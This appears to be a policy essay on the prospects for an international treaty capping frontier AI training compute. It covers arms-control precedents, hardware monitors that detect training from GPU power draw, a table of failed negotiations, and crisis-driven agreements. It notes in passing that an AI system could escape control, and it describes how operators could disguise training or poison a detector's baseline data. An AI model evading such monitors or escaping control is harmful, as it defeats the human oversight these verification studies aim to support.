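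In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. By then, neither side had the right to inspect the other. Washington also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build as many of these missiles as it liked. The United States withdrew in August 2019. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* groups the treaty with two other abandoned agreements, on observation flights and conventional forces, that had made relations between Russia and the West more predictable.

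### Twenty-four technologies

Some technologies are harder to inspect than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined all 24 technologies that, by their definition, states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. They divided these into 29 cases because some technologies changed over time. They asked whether outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspection riskier because an inspector who comes to see one thing will see many others.

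| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements face few obstacles | 16 cases, such as warships. Agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | 6 cases, such as nuclear material. Agreements need intrusive inspections | 5 cases, such as drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements |

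Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of this table a "dead zone". The one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no working verification system. Space weapons moved into the dead zone in the 1970s, when spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. During the first attempt, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned systems.

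Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and think attempts to control it will face insurmountable problems. Military AI will look like civilian AI, and anyone who examines the software closely enough to tell them apart may learn about everything else that uses it. They suggest regulating how states behave instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done. That would be too late if an AI system had already escaped control.

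Their forecast extrapolates to AI from 24 other technologies. It also concerns limits on military AI, whereas a cap on training compute would cover military and civilian models alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1920s, when governments that could not distinguish army trucks from civilian ones could have banned all motor vehicles. Such a ban would have been easy to check but ruinously expensive. A training cap would also make everyone give up something valuable, and it would avoid only part of the secrecy problem. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from the ordinary use of models, in buildings full of military and commercial secrets.

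Coe and Vaynman attribute the missile limits of 1972 to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves became easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union put them in underground silos while its civilian space rockets grew larger and kept their own launch sites. Both changes probably helped. The second explanation suggests that an AI treaty could make training easier to recognise, for example by requiring the slow cables that Scher and colleagues propose for sites that only run finished models.

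### What monitors can detect

Researchers have begun to test whether an outsider can detect AI training without reading what a chip computes. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted activity, either running a finished model or sitting idle, to flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training hidden in five ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 periods of training concealed among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

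Measuring electric current is closer to the missile sensor of 1987 than to an inspector with a password, since the current presumably reveals much less than the model itself. But Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, and he did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to fool the detector. At the same error rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, although inspectors could combine the signals to reduce that number.

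A dishonest operator could also tamper with the recording of permitted activity that the detector learns from. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of the recording used to set the alarm threshold, the detector no longer detected one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Two other experiments from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. In their first tests against some disguises, detection fell as low as 43 per cent, though in one of the experiments it returned to at least 98 per cent in a second test.

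Other methods are at an earlier stage or have narrower aims. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that the declared work matches the fingerprints, without having to read all the data themselves. This would not settle whether the declared work was allowed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and rates checking a chip's location by how quickly it responds to a signal as novel but not invasive.

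Monitors on chips cannot find undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects inspectors to know about the large data centres but says they may miss small secret ones. If states don't trust the monitors, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), they could demand to see all the work on every chip, or switch the chips off and let a rival confirm that they are off. Switching them off would leave few secrets to expose, but the data centre would earn nothing.

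The claim that inspection must expose vital secrets therefore holds for inspectors who read models and code, but it may not hold for sensors that detect only whether training is happening. Leicht objects that researchers have made verification technically possible without making it convincing to governments that suspect everything. The objection is fair, and a test on one chip in a laboratory won't change those governments' minds.

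### Whether governments will authorise limits

No government has yet authorised its delegates to negotiate a cap on frontier training. The prediction that none ever will depends on the claims about gains and secrecy, so it can't be more certain than they are. Better sensors alone would not change a government's instructions to its delegates. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it matters whether they can enforce one. Still, governments can let specialists work on verification before deciding about limits, as they did with nuclear tests in 1958.

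Governments also change. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty from new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. The arrival of MacDonald and Hoover in 1929 and of Gorbachev in 1985 fits that argument. Hitler's arrival in 1933 had the opposite effect, so a change of leader makes failure less certain but doesn't make a treaty likely. Pessimists have good reason to expect no cap in the next year or two, but the claim that delegates will never have authority to accept one is a guess.

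### What the failed cases can prove

The cases in the table stopped before agreement, never took full effect or left out states that mattered.

| Years | Subject | Stage reached | What stopped or limited it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–20 | American membership of the League of Nations | Signature | The Senate and Wilson disagreed over reservations | The League began without the United States |
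| 1927 | Cruisers | Bargaining | Navies had fixed their demands | Treaty in 1930 |
| 1932–34 | General disarmament | Bargaining | French and German aims conflicted, then Germany left | Rearmament |
| 1946 | Atomic energy (Baruch Plan) | Commission vote | Neither power would take the first risk | Soviet bomb in 1949, Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 |
| 1958 | Surprise attack | Agenda | Governments had not agreed on a purpose | No date to resume |
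| 1958–63 | All nuclear tests | Bargaining | Dispute over inspections | Partial ban in 1963 |
| 1981–83 | Intermediate-range missiles | Bargaining | Both capitals rejected the available terms | Treaty in 1987 |
| 1995–2001 | Inspections for biological weapons | Draft text | The United States rejected the draft | Talks never resumed |
| Since 1995 | Fissile material | Mandate | Rival conditions, then Pakistan's objections | No treaty |
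| Since 1996 | All nuclear tests | Adoption | Nine required states have not ratified | Very few tests, but no treaty in force |
| Since 1997 | Greenhouse gases (Kyoto) | Entry into force | The United States stayed out | Canada withdrew in 2012 |
| Since 1997 | Landmines | Entry into force | The United States, Russia and China stayed out | Five members left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Since 2014 | Autonomous weapons | Mandate to "elaborate" | Russia and the United States resisted binding rules | Text due by 2028 |
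| Since 2021 | Ban on nuclear weapons | Entry into force | No nuclear-armed state joined | Existing arsenals unaffected |
| 2024 | US-China talks on AI risks | One meeting | No second round before Biden left office | New dialogue in 2026 |
| Since 2024 | AI and human rights | Signature | Only the EU had ratified by October 2026 | Not in force |
| 2025–26 | AI declarations (Paris and A Coruña) | Endorsement | The United States declined both, China one | No binding limits |

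Three of these seventeen failures, those on cruisers, nuclear tests and missiles, each led within a few years to a binding treaty between the same rivals. On cruisers and nuclear tests, the governments settled for less than they had first discussed.

The table can't give a failure rate, because most of its cases were selected for having failed. Adding ten agreements that governments did conclude, such as the naval treaty of 1922 and the ban on blinding lasers, would cut the rate from 100 to 63 per cent. Adding routine treaties on postal services or air traffic would cut it much further. A true rate would require a list of every serious attempt, including proposals that officials dropped before outsiders heard of them. It would also depend on when the cases were counted. The missile talks looked like a failure in 1983 and a success in 1991, and the treaty they produced is no longer in force.

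Concluding a treaty does not guarantee that it works. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make other treaties more effective, and Poirier and Hoffman recommend it to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. These findings give reason to doubt that a compute treaty without penalties would work. They do not show that negotiations fail, because the review covers only treaties that states had already made, and scholars have studied only a small share of the more than 250,000 that exist.

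The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is one of the best-known treaty successes. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Rich countries set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined the protocol. Every member of the United Nations now belongs. After 2012, emissions of one banned chemical rose unexpectedly. Scientists detected the increase in the air and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

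An AI treaty would lack two of the Montreal Protocol's advantages. Manufacturers could sell other chemicals in place of CFCs, whereas a company that gives up a frontier model has nothing equivalent to sell. Other countries could also detect cheating because the emissions spread through the atmosphere, but a hidden training run would not release such evidence. The Protocol shows that states can restrain a profitable technology in time, but it is weak evidence about a technology that governments also want for their armed forces.

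The claim that comparable attempts have failed is true of many attempts, false of others, and weak evidence about AI either way.

### Whether a crisis would change positions

Leicht also makes an argument about timing that would apply even if governments' interests matched. Governments are still learning how much AI matters, and each time one changes its mind, it reopens what its officials have agreed. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about products. When AI became politically important, heads of government took over from the specialists, distrusted the earlier compromises and nearly abandoned the law. A treaty that took five years to negotiate might go through several such reversals.

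He concludes that governments will make narrow agreements after something has gone wrong, probably in rushed meetings of leaders. His examples are the 1922 naval treaty, which became possible when Britain could no longer afford the arms race, and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, neither of which lasted. Leicht thinks the United States will be interested only in "tough-love bilateral horse-trading", and the dialogue that Bessent and He Lifeng opened during trade talks in 2026 fits that description well.

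The usual reply to sceptics is that crises can change positions faster than they expect, as Hiroshima did for a time. Agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl within about a year, and the discovery of the ozone hole within a little over two. These cases show that positions can move, but they largely fit the view of Leicht, who expects crises to produce agreements and doubts only that governments will act beforehand. They are also crises that people remember because something came of them. After the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits, but the two governments agreed only on a dialogue and a channel for warnings.

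A crisis might therefore produce a cap on training, or only a better hotline. Leicht recommends preparing short proposals that leaders could adopt separately and quickly during a crisis. For a cap, leaders would also need monitoring equipment that both countries had already tested on large data centres, because building and installing equipment that a rival would trust would take much longer than reversing a policy.
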